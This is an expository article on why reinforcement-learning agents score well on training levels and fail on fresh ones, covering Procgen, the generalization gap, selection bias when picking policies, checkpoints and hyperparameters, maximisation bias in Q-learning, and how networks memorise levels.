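# Why game-playing agents can score well in training and fail on fresh levels

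## Training levels, test levels and the score of a policy

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, often a computer game, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more numerical rewards. It trains on only a sample of what the environment can produce, such as a few hundred mazes out of billions. It can score far higher on those mazes than on fresh ones from the same source, where it sometimes does no better than pressing buttons at random. Researchers study this as the problem of generalization in reinforcement learning.

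### A mouse in a maze

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) introduced Procgen, a benchmark of sixteen games for measuring generalization. In one of these games, Maze, a mouse must find the only piece of cheese in a maze. At every step the agent receives the screen as a 64-by-64-pixel image and moves the mouse up, down, left or right. Reaching the cheese gives a reward of 10, and nothing else gives any reward. An *episode* is one play from start to end, and its *return* is the total reward, here either 10 or 0.

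An agent's *policy*, written $\pi$, is the rule it uses to turn a screen into a move. In current agents the policy is a neural network that usually outputs a probability for each possible move. Training adjusts the network to make moves that led to high returns more probable. Afterwards the experimenter freezes the network and measures how well it plays.

Each individual maze is a *level*. A generator program builds it from a *seed*, a whole number that starts a random number generator. The seed determines the maze's size (from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 cells), its walls, the place of the cheese and the look of the tiles. The same seed always yields the same maze, so an experimenter can state exactly which levels an agent trained on. Experiments on Procgen's easy setting usually use 200 training levels. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value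 Dynamics* (2026), for example, uses levels 0 to 199 of each game for training and an unlimited stream from level 200 onwards for testing.

### The expected return and the generalization gap

Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, treat such a game as a whole collection of decision problems, one for each seed. The seed is the "context": the game draws it at the start of an episode and keeps it until the episode ends. Let $p(\ell)$ be the probability that the generator produces level $\ell$, and let $R(\pi,\ell)$ be the average return of policy $\pi$ over many episodes in that level. The expected return of the policy over everything the generator can produce is then

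$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\ell \sim p}\,[R(\pi,\ell)] = \sum_{\ell} p(\ell)\,R(\pi,\ell).$$

This is the number one would like to know. Nobody can compute it by playing every level, because there are far too many (a game with 32-bit seeds has about four billion). What an experimenter has during training is the average over $n$ training levels $\ell_1,\dots,\ell_n$, the *in-sample score*:

$$\hat{J}_{\text{in}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} R(\pi,\ell_i).$$

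For a policy that somebody had fixed before drawing these levels, the average would be a fair estimate of $J(\pi)$. Training, however, shaped the policy on these very levels, and the in-sample score therefore tends to come out too high. A fair estimate needs $m$ *held-out levels* $\ell'_1,\dots,\ell'_m$. They come from the same generator, and they played no part in training or in any choice that the experimenter made about the agent. The average over them is the *out-of-sample score*, and the difference between the two averages is the *generalization gap*:

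$$\hat{J}_{\text{out}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} R(\pi,\ell'_j), \qquad \text{gap}(\pi) = \hat{J}_{\text{in}}(\pi) - \hat{J}_{\text{out}}(\pi).$$

*A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ballas and Pineau, 2018) defines the gap this way, as the average score over training seeds minus the average over 100 test seeds. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (Keshari, 2026) still uses this definition, with 200 training levels and 100 held-out ones. In supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples, the order is reversed to test error minus training error, because a lower error is better.

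Suppose the mouse plays each maze once and finds the cheese in 190 of its 200 training mazes and 60 of 100 held-out mazes. The in-sample score is then 9.5, the out-of-sample score is 6.0, and the gap is 3.5 points.

The out-of-sample score equals the in-sample score minus the gap, so a researcher can improve it by raising the in-sample score or reducing the gap. Kirk and colleagues observe that researchers unconcerned with generalization raise the in-sample score and implicitly assume that the gap will stay the same. A smaller gap is not necessarily an improvement, since a mouse that wanders at random does equally badly on old and new mazes and has a gap of about zero. Cobbe and colleagues found Procgen games in which the gap was small only because both scores were poor. Keshari therefore recommends interpreting every gap alongside the random floor, the average return of a player that picks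 each action uniformly at random. Kirk and colleagues would report the gap as a second measure beside the out-of-sample score. In their example, an algorithm has a better out-of-sample score than its rival but also a much larger gap. One may still prefer the rival for a new setting where only the in-sample score is available, because its smaller gap makes that score a safer guide.

### Chance fixed with the level and chance at every step

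$R(\pi,\ell)$ is itself an average, because the same policy can have different outcomes in the same maze. The policy may sample its moves from a probability distribution, and the game may add chance of its own. Suppose the floor is slippery and one move in ten sends the mouse sideways. The generator drew the walls at random once, when it built the level, but the game decides at random at every step whether the mouse slips.

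A policy can memorise the layout of a maze because it stays the same in every episode. If the cheese in maze 17 lies to the left of the second fork, a network that recognises maze 17 can learn to turn left there. The mouse's slips are random, so a slip at step twelve in one episode will probably not happen at step twelve in the next, and the policy cannot memorise it. The most it can learn is how often slips happen and how to move so that they do little harm, which applies in every maze.

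Written out in full, the expected return contains one average inside another:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\text{level}}\big[\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{steps}}[\,\text{return} \mid \text{level}\,]\,\big].$$

A million episodes in 200 mazes give an almost exact estimate of a policy's average score within each maze, but the average across mazes is still estimated from only 200 samples. The number of episodes or steps is therefore a poor measure of how much of an environment an agent has seen.

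In a simulator, it is easy to mistake part of the level for chance during play. Moves in Procgen have no random outcomes. Even in Chaser, a relative of Pac-Man whose enemies appear to make random decisions, the level's seed determines those decisions, as Cobbe and colleagues mention in a footnote. A player that repeats its moves in the same level meets the same enemies in the same places, so the enemies' movements are part of the level, like its walls. Zhang and colleagues argue that the random seed is the only source of noise in simulators generally, and that with a fixed seed and enough data a learner will "exhaust the noise".

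The Atari games that were the field's main test for years had even less randomness. According to Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, each game started in the same state and the player's actions fully determined the rest, so an agent could score well by memorising a sequence of button presses. To prevent this, they used "sticky actions". At every step, with a probability they set at 0.25, the game ignores the agent's new action and repeats the previous one. This makes the effect of each action random, so the agent can't rely on a memorised sequence.

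Whether a random event belongs to the level or to the step can thus depend on the experimenter. If the experimenter fixes the seed for the slips along with the seed for the walls, the slips become part of the level, and the agent can memorise them too. For this reason, Kirk and colleagues exclude step-by-step randomness from the context. They assume that its seed is always drawn at random, since nobody controls such randomness outside a simulator.

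### Fresh levels and changed levels

Held-out levels, as defined above, come from the generator that made the training levels. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (2024) formally states the condition as two sets of contexts that share no members and are sampled from the same distribution. Many experiments also test agents on levels from a different distribution, or test only on those. In *Control of Memory, Active Perception, and Action in Minecraft* (2016), agents trained on 1,000 random mazes and then faced 1,000 unseen mazes of the same sizes and another 1,000 that were larger.

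A failure on the unseen mazes of familiar size is overfitting in the strict sense, because the task is the same and the policy has fitted features of its training mazes that other mazes do not share. A failure on the larger mazes is harder to interpret. The policy may have overfitted, or it may have learned to solve small mazes but lack something that only large ones require, such as a longer memory. In a game with a time limit, even a perfect player can score lower on larger levels.

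The two effects add up. Let $J'(\pi)$ be the expected return on the changed kind of level. Then

$$\hat{J}_{\text{in}}(\pi) - J'(\pi) = \big[\hat{J}_{\text{in}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big] + \big[J(\pi) - J'(\pi)\big].$$

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses the same split to bound the gap. It calls the first bracket the intrinsic error, which comes from having only a finite sample and corresponds to overfitting in supervised learning. The second is the external error, which comes from the change of distribution and corresponds to the problem of transfer. An experiment that tests on both fresh levels from the training distribution and levels from the changed distribution can estimate each bracket, since the score on the fresh training-distribution levels estimates $J(\pi)$. An experiment that tests only on the changed levels can estimate only the sum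 of the two brackets.

The labels are not always easy to apply. In the platform game CoinRun, the agent runs right, past obstacles, to reach a coin. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) drew the game's training and test levels from the same distribution and took the gap to measure overfitting. The 2019 analysis classes the same experiment as mostly external error, because the training and test sets differ in the number of levels. The disagreement is over whether to call a finite training set, such as 500 levels, a small distribution of its own or a sample from the full one. The second description seems more useful, because it implies that training on more levels from the same source should narrow the gap. The CoinRun agents did play best on test levels when they trained on a new level in every episode.

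In other cases, the change in the environment could well be the cause of a low test score. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains simulated robot bodies with PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard training algorithm) and tests them in environments with modified physical parameters. Test returns rise at first and then stall or become unstable, which the paper interprets as a sign of overfitting to the training setting. That may well be right, since a policy that gets worse on the test while it improves in training is probably specialising. But a body with different physics may also need different movements, and separating the two explanations would require also testing the policy on fresh starts with the old physics.

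### Why scores came from the training game

For a long time, most published scores in reinforcement learning involved no held-out levels. Researchers trained an agent on a game and reported how well it played that same game. If the training and test levels are identical, the gap between training and test scores is zero by construction.

*The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012), which made the Atari games a standard test, reserved five games for tuning settings such as the learning rate and chose fifty others at random for the final results. On each of those fifty, the agent trained for 5,000 episodes and then played 500 scored episodes of the same game. This split guarded against settings that suit only a few games, but it didn't test how a trained policy would perform on anything new. Machado and colleagues found that some later researchers didn't keep to the split and instead tuned on the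 whole collection or on each game separately.

One reason for this custom was that a traditional aim of the field is an agent that keeps improving as it gains experience. Machado and colleagues therefore recommended reporting the average score over the last episodes of training, with no separate test phase. Another reason was that each standard Atari game always began in the same state, so there was no other starting state to test on. Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that held-out data fits awkwardly here because the agent's own policy decides what data it collects. Withholding some of that data from the learner would test how well it uses what it has gathered, but not how well it explored. Even so, they rank success in the training environment as the weakest form of generalization and call it mere repetition.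 Nichol, Pfau and colleagues (2018), in *Gotta Learn Fast*, wrote more bluntly that the field tended to "train on the test set".

Cobbe and colleagues showed how misleading such scores can be by imitating the Atari arrangement inside Procgen. Their agents always met the same levels in the same order and had to complete each level before moving on to the next. In most games they became competent at the first several levels. When the experimenters instead chose the sequence at random, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

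The custom also rested on an argument, stated most clearly by critics of another part of the field's practice. *Protecting Against Evaluation Overfitting in Empirical Reinforcement Learning* (Whiteson, Tanner and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes overfitting to data from overfitting to an environment. In data overfitting, the product of learning, such as a policy, fits one set of data so closely that it fails on independent data from the same environment. In environment overfitting, the learning algorithm itself fits the environment too closely, because its designer made choices while watching it run on one benchmark. The paper's extreme example is Mountain Car, a textbook exercise in which a car with a weak engine must rock its way out of a valley. An "algorithm" that contains the best policy from the start, and learns nothing, will beat every algorithm that learns.

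They considered data overfitting "typically not a concern" in reinforcement learning, because an evaluator with a simulator can generate fresh data for every evaluation. Environment overfitting worried them more, because a designer can use the same simulator to try out settings without limit until little about the test remains unknown. They proposed scoring algorithms on many environments drawn from a distribution. To demonstrate this, they varied three textbook problems by adding noise and rescaling what the agent observes. They tried 3,024 settings for each of three types of agent on 25 such variants, then ran the best of each type on 100 new ones. An agent that adjusted itself to the range of its observations clearly beat one with a single wide range built in, and roughly matched one that was given the correct range in advance. This ability would have been useless on a single environment,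 because the designer could have found the range by experiment and built it into the agent.

The distribution also defines what an agent is for. Whiteson and colleagues use "fitting" to mean adapting an algorithm so that it performs better on the target distribution and worse outside it, and they regard this as always desirable. Overfitting is adapting the algorithm so that it performs better in the evaluation and worse on the target distribution. By this standard, a mouse that fails in larger mazes has a fault only if the target distribution included larger mazes.

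Fresh data guards against data overfitting only if it is fresh in the respect that matters. An agent that trains on 200 mazes can play any number of new episodes, but it still sees only 200 wall layouts, and its policy can overfit them as a classifier overfits 200 photographs. The generalization gap measures this form of data overfitting, with levels as the data points. The designer can also overfit. If someone tries ten versions of an agent on the same 100 test mazes and keeps the best, those mazes have been used to choose the agent and no longer count as held out.

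## Why the best score found on a sample is too high

When a designer tests ten versions of an agent and keeps the one that scores highest on the test mazes, that score will usually be too high, even if no version has trained on those mazes. Each score depends partly on how good the version is and partly on luck. Choosing the highest score favours versions that were lucky, and their luck will not carry over to fresh mazes.

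### The expected maximum of several scores

Suppose $K$ policies have expected returns $J_1,\dots,J_K$, and let $\hat{J}_k$ be the average return of policy $k$ over some episodes. Assume that each measurement is unbiased, so that $\mathbb{E}[\hat{J}_k]=J_k$. The highest measured score is always at least as high as the measured score of any particular policy $j$. Averaged over many repetitions of the experiment, it is therefore at least $J_j$. This holds for every $j$, including the best policy, and so

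$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_k \hat{J}_k\big] \;\ge\; \max_k J_k .$$

This is a case of Jensen's inequality. The two sides are equal only if the same policy has the top score in every repetition. The true value $J_{\hat{k}}$ of the winner $\hat{k}$ cannot exceed the best true value, so on average the winner's measured score is at least as high as its true value. In *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks*, De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña (2026) prove this for models that share one validation set and show that the excess is largest when all the true values are equal.

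Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, described the same effect in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. The chosen option tends to be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate was unbiased. In their illustration, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average.

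The disappointment shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, give an expected disappointment of 0.54 when the true values lie one standard deviation apart, and 0.07 when they lie three apart. The original paper gave the first figure as 0.22 because of a simulation error. The effect therefore matters most when comparing options that are nearly equal, such as ten variants of one agent.

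### One hundred equally good policies

Suppose that 100 policies have the same true value and that the return has a standard deviation of 1 from episode to episode. Each policy plays 25 independent episodes, each on a fresh level. The standard error of its average return, which is the typical size of the error, is $1/\sqrt{25}=0.2$. The highest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution is about 2.51 on average, so the top-scoring policy's score is about $2.51 \times 0.2 = 0.50$ too high, even though no policy has memorised anything. If that policy plays another 25 fresh levels, its expected score on them is the true value.

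With 2,500 episodes per policy, the standard error falls to 0.02 and the winner looks only 0.05 too good. The same calculation for other numbers of policies gives:

| Equally good policies | Inflation with 25 episodes each | Inflation with 2,500 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 0.06 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

The inflation falls with the square root of the number of episodes, but it grows very slowly with the number of policies. Going from 100 policies to a million only about doubles it.

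The effect is large enough to matter. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) examined public rankings of language models, including one that compares 173 models on 500 programming tasks. The two leaders had each solved 79.2% of the tasks, and the researchers estimated that selection had inflated this score by 0.9 points. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. The researchers also tested 14 such benchmarks by ranking the models on half of the tasks and rescoring them on the other half. The top model's score was off by 2.38 points on average. Keeping the tasks secret would not remove this error, because it comes from the small number of tasks and not from models having seen them.

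### When all policies play the same seeds

In the example, every policy played its own 25 levels. Experimenters more often give all of them the same 25. The measured score then has two sources of error:

$$\hat{J}_k = J_k + c + e_k .$$

The shared error $c$ arises because the 25 levels may be easier or harder than usual for every policy. It raises or lowers all 100 scores together, so it doesn't affect which policy scores highest, and it averages to zero over repetitions. The individual error $e_k$ arises because the levels may happen to suit policy $k$, and selecting the highest score inflates only this error.

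If the returns of any two policies on the same level have a correlation of $\rho$, the inflation is $\sqrt{1-\rho}$ times what it was with separate levels. With $\rho = 0.75$, it falls from 0.50 to 0.25. With $\rho = 1$, equally good policies all get the same score, so choosing the best one causes no inflation. Sharing levels makes the comparison between policies fairer, but it doesn't make the winning score reliable, because the shared error still has a standard deviation of 0.17 when $\rho = 0.75$. If the 25 levels are easier than average, all the scores are too high, and comparing the policies with each other will not reveal it.

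In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured both kinds of error. In their experiments, a language model repeatedly wrote four new versions of its own instructions, and the program kept the best version if it beat the current one on a fixed set of test questions. The individual error made up 44 to 60% of the error variance in the measured gains. When the set had 16 questions, the final score on it was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions, it was only 1 to 5 points higher.

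Fixed levels also limit how much additional episodes can reduce this overestimate. Suppose that half of the variance in the example comes from how well a policy suits a level, and the other half from chance during play. Each policy plays 100 episodes on each of 25 levels, for a total of 2,500. Repeating the levels averages out only the variance from chance, so the standard error is $\sqrt{0.5/25 + 0.5/2500} \approx 0.14$, and the winner's score is about 0.36 too high instead of 0.05. In a game without chance during play, such as those in Procgen, replaying a level with a policy that always takes its most probable action adds no information.

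### Searching for a policy on fixed seeds

Training also selects a policy by its score, from a far larger set than 100 policies. Kearns, Mansour and Ng, in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, asked how much simulated experience is needed to choose a near-best policy from a given set $\Pi$. (POMDPs are decision problems in which the agent observes only part of the situation.) In supervised learning, one labelled photograph can test every candidate classifier, and the number of photographs needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Episodes are harder to reuse. If one policy turns left at the first fork, its episode is little help in judging a policy that turns right. When every policy needs its own episodes, the amount of experience needed grows in proportion to the size of $\Pi$.

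Their solution was the *trajectory tree*. A program simulates each possible action from the first state, then each action from each resulting state, and so on to a fixed depth. Any deterministic policy follows exactly one path through the tree, and the rewards along that path give its return. One tree can therefore be used to compute a return for every policy in $\Pi$.

They proved that the number of trees needs to grow only with $\log|\Pi|$ for every policy's average over the trees to be within $\varepsilon$ of its true value, with high probability. The true value of the policy with the highest average is then within $2\varepsilon$ of the best policy's. Its average can be at most $\varepsilon$ too high and the best policy's at most $\varepsilon$ too low, so if their true values differed by more than $2\varepsilon$, the best policy would have had the higher average. For infinite sets, they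 replaced $\log|\Pi|$ with a measure based on the VC dimension, the largest number of situations in which the policies can produce every possible combination of actions.

The drawback is that the trees are large. With two actions per move and 20 moves, a complete tree has about a million endings. In *PEGASUS*, Ng and Jordan avoided this by assuming a simulator that takes its random numbers as input. They drew a set of *scenarios*, each with a starting state and a list of random numbers for the steps that follow, and evaluated every policy on the same set. The average return is then a deterministic function of the policy, so a standard optimisation method can search for its maximum. Experimenters now do the same by fixing the seeds of both the levels and the chance events during play.

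The method worked well on small problems. In a maze of 5 by 5 cells, Ng and Jordan tried all 65,536 policies that assign one of four moves to each of eight possible observations, and surprisingly few scenarios were enough to find good ones. They also used 30 scenarios to train policies with only 30 adjustable weights to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal one kilometre away. In 500 test rides with ten such policies, the longest route was about 1.07 km, whereas an earlier method had typically needed about 7 km.

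But Ng and Jordan also constructed a game in which the search fails completely. The agent makes one move from an infinite list, and every move wins 1 or loses 1 with equal probability, so every policy is worth 0. The simulator decides the outcome by drawing a random number between 0 and 1. Each move has its own set of losing intervals, with a total length of one half, and loses if the number falls in one of them. For any finite set of scenarios, some move has losing intervals that contain none of the random numbers. A policy that always makes this move scores a perfect 1 on the sample, even though it has no memory and ignores what it observes.

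A simpler simulator for the same game would make every move lose whenever the random number is at most 0.5. All policies would then win and lose in the same scenarios, so they would share the same error, and selecting the best policy would not inflate its score. How much a search can exploit fixed seeds therefore depends partly on how the simulator turns random numbers into events.

### A bound for a finite set of policies

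For a finite set of policies, it is possible to calculate how far the best in-sample score can be from the truth. Assume that every return lies between 0 and 1 and that the $n$ training levels are independent draws. For a single policy fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of an error larger than $\varepsilon$ to $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$. The probability that at least one policy in $\Pi$ has such an error is at most $|\Pi|$ times as large. Setting $2|\Pi|e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives, with probability at least $1-\delta$ and for every policy in $\Pi$ at once,

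$$\big|\hat{J}_{\text{in}}(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The policies can all play the same levels, because adding up the probabilities doesn't require their errors to be independent. With a million policies, 500 levels and $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is $\sqrt{17.5/1000} \approx 0.13$. For a single policy it would be 0.06, so choosing among a million only roughly doubles the margin. On Maze, where scores run from 0 to 10, a margin of 0.13 is 1.3 points. If a mouse chosen from a million candidates scores 9.5 on 500 mazes, its true value is very probably at least 8.2.

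This guarantee requires fixing the set $\Pi$ before drawing the levels. If a training run passes through a million networks, those networks cannot serve as $\Pi$, because each new one depends on earlier results on the levels. $\Pi$ must therefore contain every network that training could have produced on any set of levels. A network with a million 32-bit weights can take $2^{32{,}000{,}000}$ forms. With 500 levels, the bound is then about 149, even though no error can exceed 1. Bringing it down to 0.13 would take more than 600 million levels.

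A network with a bound of 149 may still generalize well. The calculation covers the worst network in the set, even if no training method would ever find it, and gives no information about the network that training did find.

*On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning* seeks a better bound by replacing the number of policies with a measure of smoothness. Like PEGASUS, it draws all random numbers before the episode, so the return is a fixed function of the network's weights. If small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the return, neighbouring networks have similar scores and need not be counted separately. The main term of the bound is proportional to $\beta\sqrt{m/n}$, where $m$ is the number of weights, $n$ is the number of episodes and $\beta$ is the greatest rate at which the return can change with the weights. $\beta$ is calculated from the smoothness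 of the policy, the rewards and the environment, and it can grow exponentially with the length of the episode because an early difference between two policies may widen at every later step.

The analysis gives reasons why long episodes and abrupt environments could increase the gap, but, as the paper acknowledges, it doesn't explain why very large networks succeed. Its smoothness result also doesn't cover environments with discrete states, such as a maze where the mouse is either in a cell or not.

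In the accompanying experiments, the gap changed in the direction the theory predicts, but the size of the change matched less well. In an artificial environment with 128 training episodes, the average gap rose from 0.20 for a network with 65,600 weights to 0.42 for one with 1.1 million. The gap about doubled, while the square root in the bound would allow a fourfold increase. With a smoother policy, the gap fell from 0.55 to 0.47.

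### Maximisation bias inside Q-learning

In the cases so far, selection inflated a score that somebody reads after the event. In Q-learning, a widely used training method, a maximum over noisy estimates affects the learning itself. The agent keeps an estimate $Q(s,a)$ of the total reward it can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, it moves this estimate towards

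$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') .$$

When an agent picks the action with the highest estimated value, it tends to pick one whose value it currently overestimates. It then adds part of that error to its estimate for the previous state, and from there to earlier ones. In *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) identify this with the optimizer's curse and describe the result as a positive feedback loop.

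The error can become large in roulette. *Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, 2010) gave an agent 170 possible one-dollar bets, nearly all with an expected loss of about five cents, and the option to walk away with \$0. After 100,000 rounds of updates, standard Q-learning valued every bet at more than \$22. The values were nearly identical, so the error hardly affected the choice between bets. But walking away always yielded exactly \$0, so noise could not inflate its value, and an agent following these values would keep gambling.

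Van Hasselt's remedy was to learn two sets of estimates from separate experience. One set selects the action and the other supplies its value. If an action's estimate in the first set is too high by chance, its estimate in the second set is no more likely to be too high as a result. The method can underestimate values, since the selected action may not be the best one, but on roulette it came close to the true values much sooner than learning with one set did. Nagarajan and colleagues trained two such sets with neural networks. Across 57 Atari games, their method overestimated less than the usual deep-learning version, which trains only one set, and scored better overall.

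This bias distorts an agent's estimates of future reward, and it can arise even while the agent keeps receiving fresh experience. It is separate from the generalization gap, because an agent with biased estimates may still earn the same average return on training and held-out levels.

### Choosing checkpoints and settings by score

After training, researchers usually make further choices by score. They keep the best of the checkpoints, which are copies of the network saved at intervals during training. They also compare hyperparameters, the settings that training does not adjust, such as the learning rate. In each case, they take the maximum of several noisy scores. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explicitly compares this to Q-learning.

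The number of test episodes or tasks limits how small a difference between checkpoints one can detect. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models by reinforcement learning, gives a 95% margin of ±16.3 percentage points with 36 tasks and ±4.4 with 500, for a model that solves half of its tasks. It advises never choosing a checkpoint based on fewer than 500 tasks. Checkpoints tested on the same tasks share part of this error, so the differences between their scores can be somewhat more precise than these margins suggest.

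Scores taken from the peak of a training curve are partly inflated in this way. In *Fork Where the Model Changes Its Mind* (2026), choosing checkpoints by their peak scores added 1.98 points on average for the baseline methods and 1.71 for the paper's own, compared with stopping all methods at the same point. Part of that gain is real, because some checkpoints are better than others, but the real part can be hard to detect. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that more validation data led to better choices among checkpoints of models trained on mathematics, but could not establish that the chosen checkpoints beat the final one on independent examples.

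Choosing the candidate with the highest score also favours erratic candidates. *Let's Play Again* (2019) warns of this for Atari agents. Suppose one policy reliably scores 6, while ten others each have a true value of 5, measured with a standard error of 2. In about 97% of experiments, at least one of the ten will score above 6, and the experimenter will choose it over the better policy.

The noise is often greater with hyperparameters, because the seed affects a whole training run, including the network's initial weights and the agent's exploration. *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them* (2023) tuned agents on several tasks, then retrained the best configurations with five new seeds. On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a two-part pendulum, the best configurations from one tuning method did more than four times worse on the new seeds.

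*The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found that the bias grows with the number of settings tried and shrinks with the number of seeds per setting. Published experiments commonly use ten seeds or fewer. An algorithm with more hyperparameters has more combinations to try, so it can appear better than a simpler one merely because its designer had more chances to get a high score by luck.

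*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a two-stage procedure in which the researcher chooses a setting on one group of seeds, then runs only that setting on a new, usually much larger group. The new runs give an unbiased score for the chosen setting, just as separate test levels do for a policy chosen on validation levels. Another setting may still be better, because luck in the first stage also influenced the choice.

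## How agents memorise levels, and how more levels weaken memorising

Choosing the luckiest of several finished policies usually raises the in-sample score modestly. Training can raise it much more, because it can produce a policy that recognises each training level and repeats the moves that earned a reward there. Such a policy may reach the highest possible in-sample score and still fail in a new maze.

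### How a network comes to recognise a level

Most agents in the experiments below learn by a *policy gradient* method, usually PPO. The agent plays a batch of episodes, and the training program compares the reward that followed each move with an estimate of that reward. The program then adjusts the network's weights so that moves that did better than the estimate become more probable on the same screen and similar ones, and moves that did worse become less probable.

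The adjustment can strengthen the connection between a move and anything on the screen. Suppose the mouse turns left at a fork in maze 17 and soon finds the cheese. The turn was correct because of where the cheese lay, but the adjustment can also connect "left" to the blue tiles and the oddly shaped wall in one corner. While the agent plays only a few mazes, the blue tiles may predict the correct move as reliably as the cheese's position does, and they may be easier for the network to detect. The in-sample score is the same whether the agent relies on the tiles or the cheese.

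More levels make such cues less reliable. Suppose a generator picks one of 20 backgrounds at random for each level. Among ten training levels, about six will have a background that no other level shares, so the background alone identifies the level. Among 1,000 levels, each background occurs about 50 times, and the correct move at the first fork varies among them. Adjustments that tie a background to a move now largely cancel out, while adjustments that tie the position of the cheese to a move still reinforce each other. A network can still tell the 1,000 levels apart by combining cues, but it needs a separate combination for each level.

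An agent trained on more levels also gets less practice on each one. In the CoinRun experiments described below, Cobbe and colleagues estimated that an agent given a new level in every episode met about two million levels during training. Over the same number of episodes, an agent with 100 levels plays each about 20,000 times, and one with 16,000 levels plays each about 125 times.

In *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018) traced the moves of an agent trained on only ten mazes. In a training maze, it walked straight to the valuable objects. In an unseen maze, it took one nearby object, then stayed around the top left corner, often walking into walls, until the episode ended after 200 steps. When the researchers started it from an unfamiliar point in a training maze, it spent the whole episode in the bottom right corner. The agent had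 apparently learned the moves for its usual routes without learning how to find a route.

They describe this as a "soft" lookup table because each entry also covers situations close to the memorised one. If something pushes the agent one cell off course, it recovers, so small random disturbances are a poor way to detect memorising.

A network that has memorised its training levels can still act confidently in a new one. Kanagawa and Kaneko (2019), in *Rogue-Gym*, trained agents to explore randomly generated dungeons, collect gold and find the stairs down. At the start of an unseen dungeon, an agent trained on ten dungeons could move up to reach gold or right to approach the stairs. But it gave moving left a probability of 85% and moving up 0.1%, and it soon got stuck in a passage. It averaged a score of 0.6 in that dungeon. An agent trained on 40 dungeons with a penalty on large weights averaged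 503.9 there, though it also rarely went for the gold at the start.

### Why value estimates depend on the level

Training pushes an agent to recognise levels partly because the agent has to estimate how much reward to expect. PPO is an *actor-critic* method, so it trains a policy (the actor) together with a value function (the critic). The value function $V(s)$ estimates the discounted reward still to come from state $s$ under the current policy. The *advantage* of a move is how much better it is than this estimate. Many agents use one network for both the policy and the value function. Its shared layers turn the screen into a list of numbers, called features, and two small output layers turn the features into move probabilities and a value.

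Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, argued that the two jobs need different information. Their example is Ninja, a Procgen game in which the agent jumps across ledges to a goal on its right. They compared two levels whose first screens differ only in decoration. The best first move is the same in both levels, but a PPO agent finishes one in 24 steps and the other in 50. Reaching the goal pays 10, so with a discount factor of 0.999 per step, the usual setting in Procgen, the values at the start are roughly

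$$10 \times 0.999^{24} \approx 9.76 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 10 \times 0.999^{50} \approx 9.51 .$$

Most of the level lies out of view, so nothing relevant on the first screen shows how long it is. To predict both values correctly, the network has to recognise the level, for instance by learning that a black background goes with the higher value and a blue one with the lower. Training the value function therefore produces features that identify levels. In a shared network the policy receives the same features and can learn to choose moves based on them.

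Raileanu and Fergus found signs of memorising in how value estimates changed during an episode. In a Ninja level, the value estimate of a PPO agent trained on 200 levels rose almost in a straight line as the agent approached the goal, which suggests that the network had learned how many steps were left. The estimate of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not rise in this way. When they trained PPO agents on six different numbers of levels between 200 and 10,000, the agents with more levels predicted values less accurately and scored better on unseen levels. This correlation is weak evidence on its own, because more levels could separately improve the policy and make values harder to predict.

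Changing the network is a better test. Raileanu and Fergus gave the value function its own network. They expected the policy network to then learn too little from policy gradients alone, whose signal is sparse and noisy, so they also trained it to predict advantages. An advantage compares moves within one situation, so it should depend less on the number of steps left. On a scale where PPO scores 100, this method averaged 131 on training levels and 162 on test levels across the sixteen Procgen games. Phasic Policy Gradient, which trains the policy network to predict values instead of advantages, averaged 145 on training levels but only 152 on test levels. In four games, Raileanu and Fergus also tried a shared network with advantage prediction, and separate networks in which the policy network predicted values. Both did worse than the full method.

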